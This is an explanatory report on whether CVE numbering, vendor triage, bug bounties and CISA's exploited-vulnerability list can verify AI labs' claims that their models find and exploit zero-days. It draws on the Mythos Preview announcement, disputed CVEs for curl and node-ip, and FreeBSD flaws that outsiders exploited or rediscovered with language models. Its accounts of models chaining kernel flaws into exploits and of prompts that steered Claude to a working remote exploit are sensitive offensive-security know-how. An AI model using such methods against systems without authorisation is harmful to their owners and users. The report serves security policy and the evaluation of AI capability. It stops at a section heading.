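# Using vulnerability disclosure institutions to verify AI labs' claims of offensive capability

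## How vulnerabilities are disclosed, and what an AI lab's claim asserts

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone break a program's security. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), these were zero-days, meaning that the people who could fix them did not yet know about them, and they included some in every major operating system and web browser. For some of them the model had also written exploits, which are working inputs or programs that make use of a vulnerability. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

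Software security already had ways of judging reports of flaws, though nobody designed them with AI labs in mind. The people responsible for a program decide whether a reported flaw is real. CVE is an international list of publicly known flaws, each with its own number. Some companies pay outsiders for valid reports. Anyone who wants to verify a lab's claims about what its model can do has to rely heavily on these institutions, so it matters exactly what each one checks.

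### Why outsiders could not check the April claim

Almost all of the evidence was secret. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, the technical post that accompanied the announcement, that over 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet. Publishing the details would have helped attackers exploit these flaws, so the team described only a few in full and conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". Outsiders could not rerun the search either, because they did not have the model. The partners had the model, but until May 2026 they had to keep their findings inside the programme (Quartz, 2026).

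The headline number was also partly an extrapolation. Anthropic had paid security contractors to check 198 of the model's reports by hand. The contractors chose the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if those rates held for the remaining findings, there would be over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more of high severity. (By 22 May, the update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the count above ten thousand, including partners' findings.) Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, objected that "thousands" rested on just 198 reviews. A random sample of 198 would be large enough to estimate the rate to within four or five percentage points, but this one probably wasn't random. Anthropic sent its highest-severity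 findings to human reviewers first, and the model's ratings may be less reliable further down the queue.

In the meantime, Anthropic offered a set of hash commitments. A hash function turns a document into a short fingerprint. In practice nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the document, or produce a second document with the same fingerprint, so a lab that publishes the fingerprint today can prove later that it already had the document. Carlini and colleagues published fifteen of these, covering exploits and reports for browsers, operating systems, cryptography libraries and a few other targets, and promised to reveal each document at most 135 days after reporting the flaw. They acknowledged that a fingerprint proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". Fifteen documents are also few compared with thousands of flaws, and because the 135 days run from the report,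 a finding still waiting for review had no deadline for being revealed.

### From discovery to publication

A finding like this usually goes through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and gives the maintainer a fixed time to fix it before publishing details. The maintainer is the vendor for commercial software, or the people responsible for the project for open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Anthropic documents its process in some detail, which makes it a convenient example.

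Disclosure starts with a candidate, which is the model's finding before anyone outside the lab has reviewed it. Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible weaknesses, ran the program to test them, and either gave up or wrote a report with steps to reproduce the flaw. A fresh copy of the model then read the report and judged whether the bug was "real and interesting". Memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, can be tested much more firmly because a standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects the bad access as it happens. Logic flaws are harder to confirm. If a login page lets in someone without a password, nothing crashes, so a reviewer has to know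 what the page was supposed to do.

The finder then checks the candidate flaws. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce them, decide whether they are real, rate their severity and write the reports (Anthropic, 2026). This is partly to avoid sending too many false alarms to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. But open-source projects can now opt in to receive the model's reports without human review, as *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) described in October. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a staff security engineer reviews each machine-found flaw before the company reports it.

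The report then goes to the maintainer through a private channel, such as a security email address or the private reporting form on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. This is when the clock starts. Anthropic has been giving maintainers 90 days. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* cuts that to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with a possible 14-day extension for a maintainer who is making progress, and a target of 7 days if attackers are already using the flaw. (Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced the change on 16 November.)

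OpenAI commits to no disclosure deadline. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) presents this as a courtesy to developers, who may need longer as models find more complex bugs. That seems reasonable for getting flaws fixed, but it makes OpenAI's own claims harder to verify. In the same post, OpenAI stated that its systems had already found zero-days in other people's software, but gave no number or examples. Without a deadline, outsiders have no date on which to expect the evidence.

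When a report arrives, the maintainer triages it by deciding whether the flaw is real, new and serious. The report may duplicate an earlier one, or it may describe a real bug that the maintainer won't fix because the bug lies outside what the project tries to defend against or sits in code that attackers can't normally reach. When Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer. Maintainers usually know the code better than anyone, though they also have reasons to prefer a lower rating for a flaw in their own product. Governments have started publishing advice for suppliers who receive such reports, including *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and Britain.

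Some vendors offer bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. Specialist platforms run bounties for many vendors, and their staff often do the first round of triage, checking whether each report qualifies for payment. A duplicate report usually earns nothing. Anthropic follows the vendor's bounty rules when it studies closed-source software. OpenAI generally does not take part in bounties.

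If the maintainer accepts the report, they release a fix, sometimes based on a patch from the finder. Users then need time to install it, so Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

Around this time the flaw normally gets a public identifier. This is the unique number of its record in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, where each record covers one vulnerability. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. Each CNA has a stated scope, and the CNA for a product is often its own vendor. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign a number. If the vendor won't ask for one or doesn't answer, the finder can apply to MITRE, a non-profit that helps run the programme and is a CNA of last resort.

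The bar for assigning a CVE number is fairly low. A CNA should assign one if it has "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, expects the flaw to become public, and has the right scope to cover it. The rules do not require it to reproduce the flaw. A CNA that still can't decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning, and anyone who disagrees can dispute the record afterwards. A low bar suits a list meant to let people be sure they are talking about the same flaw, but it makes a CVE number weaker evidence than people outside the field may assume.

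Two other labels often appear next to the CVE number. A GitHub Security Advisory, or GHSA, is an identifier that a project issues through GitHub, with or without a CVE number. One memory flaw that Anthropic reported in Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, has both: CVE-2026-15165 and GHSA-3q2h-7599-7r76. The other is a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. The score is optional in the CVE Program's record format.

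Publication comes last. A CVE record must link to at least one public source other than itself, so outsiders now have something to read about the flaw, and often a patch to study. A small number of flaws later reach the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, a clear remedy, and reliable evidence that somebody ran malicious code against a system without its owner's permission. Failed attempts count as evidence, but security research and proof-of-concept code do not, so a lab's own exploit can never put a flaw on the list.

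### The seven parts of a claim

A lab that announces that its model has found and exploited thousands of zero-days is making at least seven claims. The April post has an example of each.

- The flaws are real: the right sequence of network packets does crash a machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.
- They are new: the OpenBSD flaw had been in the code for 27 years without anyone reporting it.
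- They are serious: a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, gives a stranger on the internet full control of a file server.
- They are exploitable: the model chained several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of that operating system, into a program that turns an ordinary user into an administrator.
- The model found them, with a stated amount of human help: the researchers report that nobody intervened after the first prompt in almost all cases.
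- There are as many as stated: "thousands".
- Other models could not have done it: on a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits, where several hundred attempts by its predecessor Opus 4.6 had produced two.

A flaw can be real and previously unknown without being critical or easy to exploit, as Anthropic's own examples show. The post gives a lot of space to a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library used by a huge range of software. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching it, yet Carlini and colleagues did not consider the flaw critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart on shared hardware. That flaw let one customer's system write into the host's memory, but the model failed to turn it into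 a working exploit.

The model's results on Linux were mixed. It found many kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them. Carlini and colleagues do count nearly a dozen working exploits for attackers who already have an account on the machine. Tom's Hardware misread the remote result as meaning that the model could exploit none of its Linux findings. Remote and local attacks differ greatly in seriousness, and a bare statement that the model "exploited Linux" would hide which kind it achieved.

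Human help also varies more than the word "autonomously" suggests. For the browser exploits, the model found the flaws and built the first stage of the attack by itself, and the researchers then worked with it to make the result more damaging. Even in the fully autonomous cases, people chose the targets and paid for many attempts. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have known beforehand which one would succeed. The Firefox comparison is also limited because the exploits ran in a test setup without the browser's sandbox, the layer meant to contain such attacks.

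The disclosure institutions cover these seven parts unevenly.

| Institution | What it has to decide | Parts of a claim it was designed to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer or vendor triage | Whether to fix the flaw, and how urgently | Real, new, serious |
| CNA | Whether the flaw should have its own CVE number | Real (on reasonable evidence), distinct from flaws already listed |
| GitHub Security Advisory | What a project's users need to know | Real and serious, in the maintainer's opinion |
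| CVSS score | How bad an attack could be, and how easy | Serious, and exploitable in principle |
| Bug bounty triage | Whether the report earns a payment | Real, new, serious |
| KEV catalogue | Whether agencies must patch now | Exploitable, once attackers have tried it |

Nobody in the table has the job of counting a lab's findings. Counting CVE identifiers is an unreliable substitute because they don't match flaws one to one. One Anthropic finding in open62541, a communications library for industrial equipment, has two CVE numbers, while other maintainers have shipped fixes without an advisory.

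No one in the disclosure process is required to check how a flaw was found. The CVE rules forbid crediting people, organisations or tools in a record's description. A separate, optional credits field includes the role "tool", for naming tools used in the discovery, but the rules don't require a CVE Numbering Authority to establish whether the tool worked alone, was steered by an expert, or succeeded only after many attempts. Anthropic labels its AI-found reports as such, and OpenAI asks for credit under the name of its bug-finding agent, Aardvark, so in practice the public record of a model's role is whatever the lab supplied. The lab keeps the prompts, logs and failed runs that would show how the model found the flaw. This hardly matters for the original purpose of disclosure, because a maintainer has to write the same patch whether a person or a model found the flaw.

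### Decisions that rest on such claims

Anthropic's decision to withhold the model rested on its own assessment of these capabilities. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gave the model's ability to build exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted release. The Next Web reported, in *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, that by May the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were among the authorities monitoring the matter together, and that the Pentagon was using the model to find and patch flaws across the US government. Anthropic was also in talks with US officials about the model, and argued in the announcement that such capabilities were another reason for America and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. It planned to charge partners for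 the model once their free credits ran out, and Tom's Hardware called the whole thing a sales pitch. A commercial motive is a good reason to want somebody else to check the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

The evidence needed depends on the decision. A bank supervisor who wants faster patching has to know that the flaws are real, serious and numerous, but who or what found them matters less. Maintainers' verdicts help a lot with that. Withholding a model protects people only if others can't get the same capability elsewhere, so the case for it depends on the exploits the model can produce and on its lead over other models. Disclosure records offer very little evidence on either, and direct tests offer more. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model on hacking challenges and simulated multi-step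 attacks, and found it more capable than earlier models. The research group Epoch AI collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and concluded that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

The model's ability to find flaws was a much weaker reason to hold it back than its ability to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic had used Opus 4.6, a model already on general release, to find high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities "almost everywhere we looked".

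## Who decides what counts as a CVE: disputed and rejected records

Anthropic's public tally of its AI-found flaws counts how many have received a CVE or GHSA identifier. How strongly a CVE number indicates that outsiders have confirmed a flaw depends a lot on who assigned it. Nearly 500 CNAs can assign CVE numbers, according to *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), a post from the network security company runZero. They include software vendors, open-source projects, bug bounty companies, government response teams and researchers who look for flaws in other people's products.

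### When the vendor refuses a number

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability to include any condition that allows a violation of a product's security policy, even if that policy is unwritten. Vendors mostly decide what their products should defend against, so there can easily be disagreement about what counts as a vulnerability.

A vendor that is a CNA decides first whether a flaw gets a CVE number. If the flaw is already public, the vendor has 72 hours to decide. If the vendor declines or doesn't answer, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs. The Root has to decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, get someone else to assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

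Most flaws in coordinated disclosure are still secret at this stage, which gives the vendor more power. A vendor that accepts the flaw but doesn't want to assign a CVE ID can't prevent one from being assigned, because the finder can ask MITRE for an ID, or assign one if the finder is a CNA with the right scope. But if the vendor denies that the flaw is a vulnerability, the finder has to open a formal dispute. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, a dispute starts with the CNA responsible for the product and can go up through its Root to a Council of Roots, whose decision is final. Vendors sometimes lose these disputes. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe a case in which a vendor and a second CNA, acting for a researcher, disagreed about whether a reported flaw was a vulnerability. The second CNA took the case to MITRE and eventually published the record itself.

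MITRE usually gets involved when the vendor isn't a CNA, or when a finder has a valid dispute with one that is. Whoever requests a CVE number has to name the affected product, categorise the flaw, and state a good-faith belief that it is valid and not already listed. Before publishing, MITRE assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence for the flaw and whether its essential details are public. Like any other CNA, MITRE doesn't have to reproduce the flaw, though a vendor that writes a fix will usually have reproduced it.

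Under the rules, other CNAs should agree if a vendor decides that its product has a vulnerability, but there is no matching rule for a vendor that decides its product doesn't have one. This difference seems right, because a company rarely has much to gain by inventing flaws in its own product.

### How often anyone contests a record

A CNA can withdraw a published record by rejecting it. Common reasons are that no vulnerability exists, the record duplicates another, or the CNA has merged several records into one. A disputed record stays public with a tag and a note explaining the disagreement. The tag can be temporary or indefinite, according to *CVE Records States and Tags*, an episode of the CVE programme's podcast, We Speak CVE.

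Few published CVE records are disputed or later rejected. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board who used to run vulnerability response at CISA, counted them for runZero on 7 January 2026. Of 40,480 records with a 2025 number, 120 carried the disputed tag, and CNAs had rejected about 100 after publication. They had also rejected 1,545 numbers that never reached publication, typically because a CNA had reserved a number and then found that the flaw was a duplicate or not a vulnerability. CNAs usually leave disputed records in place, but 2024 was unusual in that they rejected 82 of that year's disputed records and kept 105.

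So roughly 0.3% of the 2025 records were in dispute, but that probably isn't their error rate. Beardsley points out that most records may be fine, or that disputing one may be so much trouble that people only do it when they are really annoyed. People had also had only a few weeks to dispute records from late 2025, and maintainers can't dispute a record they don't know about.

### A harmless bug scored 9.8

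According to curl's *Bogus report filed by anonymous* (2023), the security team for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received a bug report in July 2019 about the setting for how long to wait before retrying a failed transfer. A sufficiently large number overflowed and became a much shorter wait. The team classed this as a plain bug and fixed it within two days. Four years later, somebody anonymous obtained a CVE number for it. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) how the project learned of the record on 25 August 2023, when a member of its mailing list emailed to ask about it.

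The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores to CVE records, then rated the bug 9.8 out of 10. The change log for *CVE-2020-19909* (2023) shows that the NVD assumed an attacker anywhere on the network, without an account or any help from the user, could read everything, change everything and shut the system down. None of this follows from a retry delay that is too short. On 5 September, after Stenberg's post had drawn a lot of attention, the NVD replaced the assessment with one that gives a score of 3.3. In the new assessment, the attacker must already have an account on the machine and can cause only a slight loss of availability.

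curl asked MITRE to reject the record, and MITRE refused. Its argument was that an integer overflow is a valid weakness, and that retrying much more often than the user asked could amount to denial of service. MITRE marked the record as disputed instead. This reasoning is defensible on paper, but it doesn't identify anything an attacker gains. Anybody who can choose the retry delay can simply choose a short one.

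Some programmers defended the record on different grounds. This kind of overflow is undefined behaviour in C, meaning that the language standard puts no limits on what the program may do next, so they argued that a security hole can't be ruled out in principle. Stenberg (2023), in *Bogus CVE follow-ups*, dismissed this as a philosophical exercise. The argument does seem too broad, since it would turn a huge number of ordinary bugs into vulnerabilities. He also mentions that PostgreSQL, a database project, received a similarly bogus record at almost the same time.

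The people best placed to judge the flaw had therefore done so in 2019, but it still got a CVE number. The current rules might have helped a little, because a CNA that isn't the vendor should now make a reasonable effort to notify the vendor before assigning one. However, a CNA of last resort that is short of resources may skip this step if the vendor isn't a CNA.

The dispute over node-ip, a small JavaScript library for handling internet addresses, concerned a bug with a more plausible security effect. Versions before 1.1.9 could mistake an unusual spelling of a machine's own address, such as 0x7f.1, for a public internet address. This is a security risk only if an application fetches addresses supplied by strangers and relies on node-ip to block internal ones. An attacker might then get the application to fetch something private. The CVE Program's *CVE-2023-42282* (2024) says only that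 the library "might allow" such an attack.

The severity score reflected none of that. It was again 9.8, based on the same assumptions as curl's original score. Gooding (2024) reported in *node-ip Maintainer Restores GitHub Repo After Archiving Due to Overblown CVE Rating* that the library's maintainer, Fedor Indutny, responded by making the project read-only at the end of June 2024, and reopened it a week later after GitHub had lowered the severity in its own advisory. But OSV's *CVE-2023-42282* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, still listed the score as 9.8 after an update in October 2026.

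Neither case involved AI, but both matter for AI labs' claims because language models are good at writing reports that correctly name a recognised type of weakness. Such a report can get a CVE number, and sometimes a critical score, without anybody showing what an attacker would gain.

### Working exploits that FreeBSD documented instead of fixing

Flaws that should have a CVE number but don't are harder to spot, because there is no record to dispute. In August 2026 the security firm Calif published three working attacks on FreeBSD, described in *The Taking of FreeBSD One Two Three* (2026). Each gives a stranger on the network full control of the machine.

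All three attacks exploit the part of the FreeBSD kernel that lets a computer act as shared storage. This part has an optional high-availability mode, in which two machines mirror each other so that one can take over if the other fails. In this mode, the kernel listens on a network port and accepts any connection without a password. The messages it receives contain raw memory addresses, which it uses without checking. One exploit uses this to read and write any part of the kernel's memory. Another relies on a flaw that only allows writing and also corrupts nearby memory. The third and hardest overflows a 64-byte buffer, because the kernel never checks whether the entries in a message will fit.

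Calif reported the flaws in March and April. FreeBSD's developers agreed that the attacks were possible and acknowledged in their commit message that anyone who can reach the port can run code on the machine. But they reasoned that the connection is supposed to be a private link between two storage machines and should never touch an untrusted network. The protocol sends memory addresses over the link by design, so preventing the attacks would mean redesigning the protocol. Mark Johnston, a FreeBSD developer, instead added a warning to the manual that the protocol "effectively permits remote code execution on the peer node". Calif thought this was a reasonable decision for a system that only makes sense on a trusted link, and FreeBSD cleared Calif to publish the exploits.

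Calif gives no CVE number for any of the three remote flaws. Its May post on the same project, *An AI audit of FreeBSD* (2026), does give numbers for other flaws, such as CVE-2026-45250, which lets an ordinary user become administrator. The three remote flaws therefore seem to have had no numbers when Calif published, though some may have been assigned without Calif mentioning them.

There is a decent argument that the rules wouldn't have called for CVE numbers, but there are also reasons to think they would. High-availability mode is off unless an administrator sets it up, and CNAs should not treat well-documented changes from the default settings as vulnerabilities. But the warning went into the manual only after Calif's reports, so the danger doesn't seem to have been well documented when Calif found it. CNAs should also assign a number when people other than the vendor need to take action,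 and administrators who use this mode need to make sure that strangers can't reach the port. (Calif names one commercial storage product, TrueNAS Enterprise, that uses the mode.) Many of these administrators are more likely to notice a CVE record than a new paragraph in a manual.

These flaws are better evidence of what a model can do than most CVE records. The exploit code is public, so anyone with a spare machine can run it. Calif also published the prompts. The audit began with a single request to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Opus 4.6. Over 25 copies of a smaller model then read more than 35 kernel source files, and Opus checked their results. The audit produced 39 findings, three of which became the exploits. People also gave the model some direction through the opening prompt, which listed the network protocols to examine and asked for the storage code behind them.

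A count of CVE numbers may miss all three exploits. By contrast, Anthropic's dashboard counts a finding as a true positive if reviewers confirm it is real, even if the maintainer won't fix it. Both methods are reasonable, but they can give very different totals for the same work.

### Who gains from more numbers, and who from fewer

A vendor that acts as its own CNA has some reason to keep its CVE count down. Customers may read a long list of CVEs as a sign of poor quality, and every record creates work. The vendor can decide that a report doesn't describe a vulnerability, or it can use what MITRE calls a "bug bar" and assign CVEs only to flaws above a certain level of risk. It can also group several flaws under one CVE, as Mozilla does with many memory flaws in Firefox.

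The rules discourage that kind of merging. CNAs should give separate numbers to flaws that can be fixed independently, and use a single number only when they can't tell. But these are recommendations, and some CNAs evidently weren't following them. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 2 September, the Board planned a vote on turning the relevant ones into requirements. It also asked for a set of penalties that could end in removal from the programme.

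Finders have the opposite incentive. Researchers can list CVEs on their CVs as public credit, and labs can announce their totals. Splitting one finding into three CVEs makes a lab's model look better with no downside for the lab, while a vendor would rather see one. These incentives can affect the count even when both sides are honest, because the number of flaws in a tangled piece of code is often a matter of judgement.

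The Linux kernel's developers run their own CNA and assign CVE numbers to a very wide range of bug fixes, on the grounds that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable in some setting. The same model could therefore collect far more CVE numbers from a month spent on Linux than from a month on Firefox, without finding anything more dangerous. Comparing labs by CVE count would partly measure which software they chose to search.

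### AI labs as numbering authorities

At least two AI labs are CNAs, but only for their own products. OpenAI (2025) assigns numbers to flaws that outsiders report in its software, and only if they are exploitable and important, which is a stricter test than "reasonable evidence". It doesn't assign numbers to ways of getting a model to break its content rules. *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery* (Callahan, 2026) reported that Anthropic became a CNA on 28 July 2026. Its scope is the software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes. So neither lab can assign a number to a flaw that its model finds in, say, FreeBSD. The number is more useful as evidence because someone else has to assign it.

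AI companies may soon be able to assign CVE numbers to the flaws their models find in other people's software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets out terms for an initial six months. The programme's reason is that AI companies may find vulnerabilities faster than the existing process can absorb them. Epoch AI counted more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity records in June 2026 as in any previous month. GovExec (2026) reported that CISA's Lindsey Cerkovnik said the CVE Program may also need people with AI expertise in its leadership.

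The pilot is stricter than the ordinary rules in one respect. Participants must provide reproducible evidence and have a human validate each finding. They must not assign a number if the vendor is a CNA, and they must give any other vendor 72 hours to get one elsewhere. They should also leave out flaws that an attacker could reach only in a setup that is unsupported or has no real-world importance. A FreeBSD storage link on an open network might well fall under that exclusion.

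The lab would supply the evidence, choose who validates it, and assign the CVE number. It would also do this where there is least outside scrutiny, because the excluded vendors are the ones with their own process for judging reports. The pilot even encourages labs to look at products whose vendors don't respond, which is a good way to protect users who might otherwise get no warning. But a number that a lab assigns to its own finding gives anyone verifying the lab's claims very little evidence beyond the lab's word.

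The Board seems aware of some of the problems. At its 19 August meeting, it asked for a small group to review how the programme should handle scope, duplicates and credit for AI-found flaws, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

### What the credit line leaves out

Readers can mistake a line crediting the finder for a statement about how the discovery happened. FreeBSD's advisory for CVE-2026-4747, a flaw that Anthropic reported, credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic", as the security company Penligent notes. Those words would fit whether Carlini typed one prompt and did nothing more, spent a week steering the model towards the right function, or found the bug himself and used Claude to write it up.

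The structured credits in a CVE record aren't much better. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) reproduces a record that OpenAI assigned for a flaw in its own Atlas browser. The record lists "s1r1us and sudi of hacktron.ai" as finders but doesn't show whether they found the flaw by hand or with an AI system. Calif's published prompts reveal far more about human help than either credit does.

### How much weight a number can bear

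A CVE number is good evidence that the flaw is real when the vendor assigned it, since the vendor knows the code and has admitted to a problem in its own product. MITRE has no commercial stake in whether the flaw is real, but it may have assigned the number based on little more than the finder's description. Anyone using CVE numbers to check a lab's total should therefore look at who assigned each one, and count separately any that the lab assigned itself.

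Even a CVE number assigned by the vendor doesn't establish that the flaw was unknown when the model found it, that anyone can exploit it in practice, or that the model found it without much help. The curl bug had been public and fixed for four years when it got a CVE number. FreeBSD's manual now includes a warning about a working attack that apparently has no CVE number.

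## One FreeBSD flaw, reproduced and rediscovered by outsiders

CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in FreeBSD's network file server, was one of the findings Anthropic highlighted in its April announcement. FreeBSD had already fixed it by then, so anyone could download the old code and test other models on it. At least four security companies and one independent blogger did so.

Some outsiders tested reproduction, or triggering a known flaw again. This can confirm that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. Others tested rediscovery, or finding the flaw again without knowing what it is. This helps show whether other models could have found it first. Many of the rediscovery tests were only partly blind, because the testers told the model where to look.

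### The report, the fix and Calif's exploit

FreeBSD machines can share files over a network through NFS. When administrators combine NFS with Kerberos, a login system, the kernel checks a signature on each incoming packet. During this check, the kernel copied part of the packet into a fixed-size block of memory without making sure it would fit. An oversized packet could overwrite the neighbouring memory, and an attacker could use a carefully built one to take control of the machine. The bug had been in the code since November 2008.

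Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported the FreeBSD flaw on 19 March 2026, according to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's public entry for it. FreeBSD's developers had written a fix by 24 March. In *rpcsec_gss*, the message accompanying the fix, the developer markj (2026) confirmed that the flaw let an unauthenticated user run code on the server. MITRE's *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026) shows that FreeBSD assigned the CVE number itself.

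On 26 March, FreeBSD (2026) published the advisory that credits Carlini and Claude. It doesn't name a version of Claude. Its description of the problem says an attacker doesn't have to log in first, but its impact statement refers to "an authenticated user". The developers' fix message and Anthropic's report both support the description, so anyone who scored the flaw's severity from the impact statement alone would probably rate it too low.

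Three days later, the security firm Calif had a working attack. Calif's *MAD Bugs* describes how somebody at the firm gave Claude a link to the advisory, asked it to set up a vulnerable machine, and then asked for an exploit. About eight hours later, after working for roughly half of that time, Claude had one that gave full control of the machine.

Calif published all 44 prompts. Many were short nudges or questions about the test setup, but some gave real direction. The person told Claude that FreeBSD lacked a defence that would have made the job harder, suggested looking at how an earlier FreeBSD exploit had obtained a command prompt, and rejected an idea that would have required access to the machine beforehand.

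Calif's result is strong evidence that the flaw is exploitable. The firm mentions that someone had privately shared another Claude-written exploit with it, without saying when, but its own attack works differently. However, Calif's exploit seems to have relied on a Kerberos server in the test setup, which a stranger on the internet might not be able to use. The evidence for an attack without any login therefore comes from FreeBSD's developers and Anthropic. Calif also acknowledged that FreeBSD was an easier target than a modern Linux kernel because two common defences were missing.

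### What only Anthropic can vouch for

On 7 April, Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found the flaw and written an exploit for it. They had used the same prompt as for OpenBSD, but also asked for exploits so that they could submit the most severe flaws first. The model scanned hundreds of kernel files over several hours and produced a working exploit, with no human involved after the initial request. They also mentioned that Opus 4.6 had exploited the flaw with human guidance for an outside company, almost certainly Calif.

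Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the claim that the model worked autonomously. In his email to FreeBSD, Carlini wrote that he had used a language model to find the bug and had validated it himself. This is compatible with the April account, since a person can check a finding after a model produces it. Neither the email nor FreeBSD's credit line mentions Mythos, so outsiders must rely on Anthropic's statement about which model it was.

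The April post also makes the flaw sound broader than it is. It describes an attack that lets anyone take over "a machine running NFS", but a FreeBSD kernel is vulnerable only if it has loaded the Kerberos module. Carlini had called that module non-standard in his email to FreeBSD.

Anthropic's dates for the flaw are also inconsistent. Its entry includes a fingerprint of the report, with a commitment date of 20 March. But the file that Anthropic revealed on 2 June contains a creation time of 14 May, so its fingerprint can't have existed in March. The discrepancy matters little here, because FreeBSD had reserved a CVE number by 24 March and must have known about the flaw by then, but it would matter a lot if the fingerprint were the only evidence of the date.

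### Small models that knew where to look

On the day of the announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much of this capability was already widely available. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which develops a commercial AI system for finding vulnerabilities. He gave eight models the vulnerable function, told them it handled login data from the network and that the length of the data came from the packet, and asked for a security assessment. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight flagged the overflow, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

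The prompt made the bug much easier to find, because the bug is a missing check on a length and the models had just read that an attacker controls that length. Fort accepts that the result is an upper bound on how well these models would do scanning a whole codebase by themselves.

As a control, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the small models the function after FreeBSD had fixed it, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort repeated this test with seven models and published the results on 9 April. In 13 of 19 runs, the model called the fixed code vulnerable. The usual mistake was to say that the length might be negative, which is impossible because the code stores it as an unsigned number. A model that calls nearly everything vulnerable can get a perfect score when the right answer is always "vulnerable", so the original eight out of eight is weak evidence. Only GPT-OSS-120b,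 an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run, was right every time on both versions.

AISLE's next test was much better. Fort's *System Over Model* introduced nano-analyzer, a deliberately simple tool that scans a codebase one file at a time. A cheap model first writes a briefing on what the file does and where outside data enters it. A second request asks for bugs, and several rounds of sceptical review then try to remove false reports. Fort ran nano-analyzer three times with each of six models on the 1,653-line file that contains CVE-2026-4747. It found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs on the fixed version. The second figure excludes any false reports of other flaws.

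AISLE also scanned the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. Unlike the test on the single file, this scan was a search for new bugs, and Fort doesn't report that it found CVE-2026-4747. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, and AISLE examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. FreeBSD's NFS maintainer, Rick Macklem, confirmed one bug, and the security team was still investigating a 26-year-old memory error. All of AISLE's runs, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost a total of under $100 in model fees.

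Fort argues that the scanner would do just as well on the known flaw in a full scan, because it treats every file separately. That seems right about detection, but it is less clear whether the flaw would have ranked among the 30 to 40 findings that anyone read.

The cost comparison is also shaky. Fort compares his result with a price "in the tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic's, but Anthropic never published a price for the FreeBSD work. The closest figure in its post is the total cost of the OpenBSD search.

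### False alarms on fifty files

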